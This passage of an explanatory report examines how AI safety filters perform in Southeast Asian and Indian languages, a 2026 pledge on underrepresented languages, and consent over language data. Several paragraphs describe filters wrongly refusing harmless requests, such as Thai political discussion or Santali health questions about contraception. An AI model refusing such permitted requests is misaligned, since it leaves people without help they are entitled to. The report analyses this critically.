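| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 (−1.8) | 98.0 (−1.0) | 65.8 (−0.5) |
| LlamaGuard-4 12B | 92.6 (−8.0) | 94.6 (−9.9) | 46.0 (−13.6) |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 90.1 (−8.5) | 91.8 (−5.4) | 45.7 (−11.8) |

Averaged over all 20 models, scores were 5 to 6 points lower in the regional languages, and lowest in Tamil and Burmese. LlamaGuard-4, a purpose-built filter, lost at least 8 points on every set, while the general model Gemma 3 27B lost 2 or less. A developer who picked a filter by its English score on general requests would prefer LlamaGuard-4.

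The last column is low even in English, which suggests that filters lack local knowledge of what counts as harmful in Southeast Asia. *SEA-Guard* (2026) gives an example in which leading filters let through a request based on the assumption that all Indonesians are Muslim. Some of the drop comes from the measure, because the score expected from guessing equals the share of harmful items, and that share differs between sets.

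People from the same country can also disagree about what is harmful. In Tasawong and colleagues' study, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family acceptable and others did not. The researchers added a "sensitive" label for such cases, then counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. A filter that follows this rule will block some political discussion that many Thais consider legitimate. Setting the rule is a political choice, which a public service should explain to its users.

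A good filter doesn't have to refuse harmless requests often. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a filter for Indic languages that blocked none of the safe but sensitive requests in the XSTest benchmark. However, XSTest was originally an English test, so this result is weak evidence about wrongful refusals on subjects specific to India. To check for those, the state health service would need its own harmless questions in Santali, including ones about contraception, bleeding and medicines, where a cautious filter is most likely to make mistakes.

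### What companies and governments have committed to

The largest joint response came on 21 September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) reports that 60 signatories adopted a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI in their own language and voice. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Sarvam, AI4Bharat and AI Singapore. They plan to build open language data, track progress with benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and protect users' privacy.

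The pledge in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* is close to a minimum standard, but it doesn't define the minimum. The signatories say that AI must work well enough for people to accomplish what matters to them. They don't list the languages, set an error rate or say how much each organisation will spend. Under this wording, a company could count the Santali speakers in the example as served even though 3% of the answers they receive are dangerous.

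Counting people also favours large languages. Santali's 7.4 million speakers are about 0.2% of the 3.4 billion, so the coalition could ignore Santali and almost reach its goal. A second target, such as a minimum number of small languages in each region, would reduce the incentive to ignore small languages.

Neither Meta nor Alibaba is listed as a signatory, although SEA-LION and other regional models have relied on their open-weight models. Both companies can still use any data the coalition publishes, but they haven't promised to.

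The pledge may become more specific. The signatories intend to work out its governance over the following year, and ABC News reports that a secretariat will track each one's promises. Readers can then judge the pledge by whether those promises include amounts, dates, languages and results that outsiders can check.

India and Singapore take part through public programmes. The signatories include Bhashini, the Indian government's translation programme, and BharatGen, a government-funded effort to build Indian models. The Indian government also publishes evaluations, but a stronger policy would require any chatbot a ministry buys to pass a test in each language its developer claims it supports.

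Singapore has invested in safety testing as well as in SEA-LION. Its AI safety institute, Singapore AISI, led the test in ten languages with Japan and the United Kingdom. The institute also describes a challenge in late 2024 in which participants from across the Asia-Pacific looked for safety failures in several languages. This work commits Singapore more to finding failures than to fixing them, because the developers of the tested models decide what to change.

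AI companies could publish more of the information they already have. Anthropic publishes scores by language on a translated knowledge test, which is better than a single multilingual average. Its head of beneficial deployments, Elizabeth Kelly, told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular." But a knowledge score doesn't measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, refuses harmless questions or replies in Hindi when someone writes in Santali. If companies also reported those three rates and the number of tokens per message, a buyer could apply all five standards.

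### Consent and control of language data

Improving how well a model handles a low-resource language usually requires collecting text or speech from the people who use it. Google is funding one of the largest such efforts, Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India. Recordings like these could help a health chatbot understand dialects that hardly appear on the web, but they also contain people's voices and sometimes details of their lives.

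The Gates coalition supports consent, data sovereignty and local ownership, but it also wants to make non-proprietary data open to all developers. These aims can conflict, because a community that releases recordings under an open licence gives up most of its control over who uses them. For example, a company could train a commercial product on Santali recordings and sell it to Santali speakers. A licence that restricts commercial use or requires payment would protect the community better, but would also keep some small developers from using the data.

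The Mozilla Data Collective, one of the signatories, lets communities share datasets on terms they choose. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, describes scraping the web for training data as the "original sin" of many AI tools. FineWeb2 shows that for languages with little text online, much of what developers scrape is scripture, so the speakers have had little say in the collection or its contents.

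One person's consent isn't always enough. A storyteller may agree to a recording of a ceremony that other members of the community consider private. Consent is also difficult to withdraw after training, because deleting a recording from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it. A consent form should therefore explain which uses a person can stop later and which they can't.

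Some communities want the technology but not outside control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition and declined to give its recordings to large technology companies. Other communities may not want anyone to collect data on their language at all. The pledge's public text doesn't address that case, and a target based on the number of people reached gives the signatories a reason to keep asking.

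If a community declines to share data, poor service in its language isn't unfair in the same way as poor service that results from neglect. But no organisation can speak for all 7.4 million Santali speakers, and a patient may want a chatbot that a cultural association opposes. The state can partly respect both the association's objection and the patient's wish. It can pay translators to write a fixed set of health answers, have doctors check them, and offer the rest of the service through Santali-speaking nurses. This requires no recordings of ceremonies or private conversations, and the translators' contract can forbid the use of their work to train other models.
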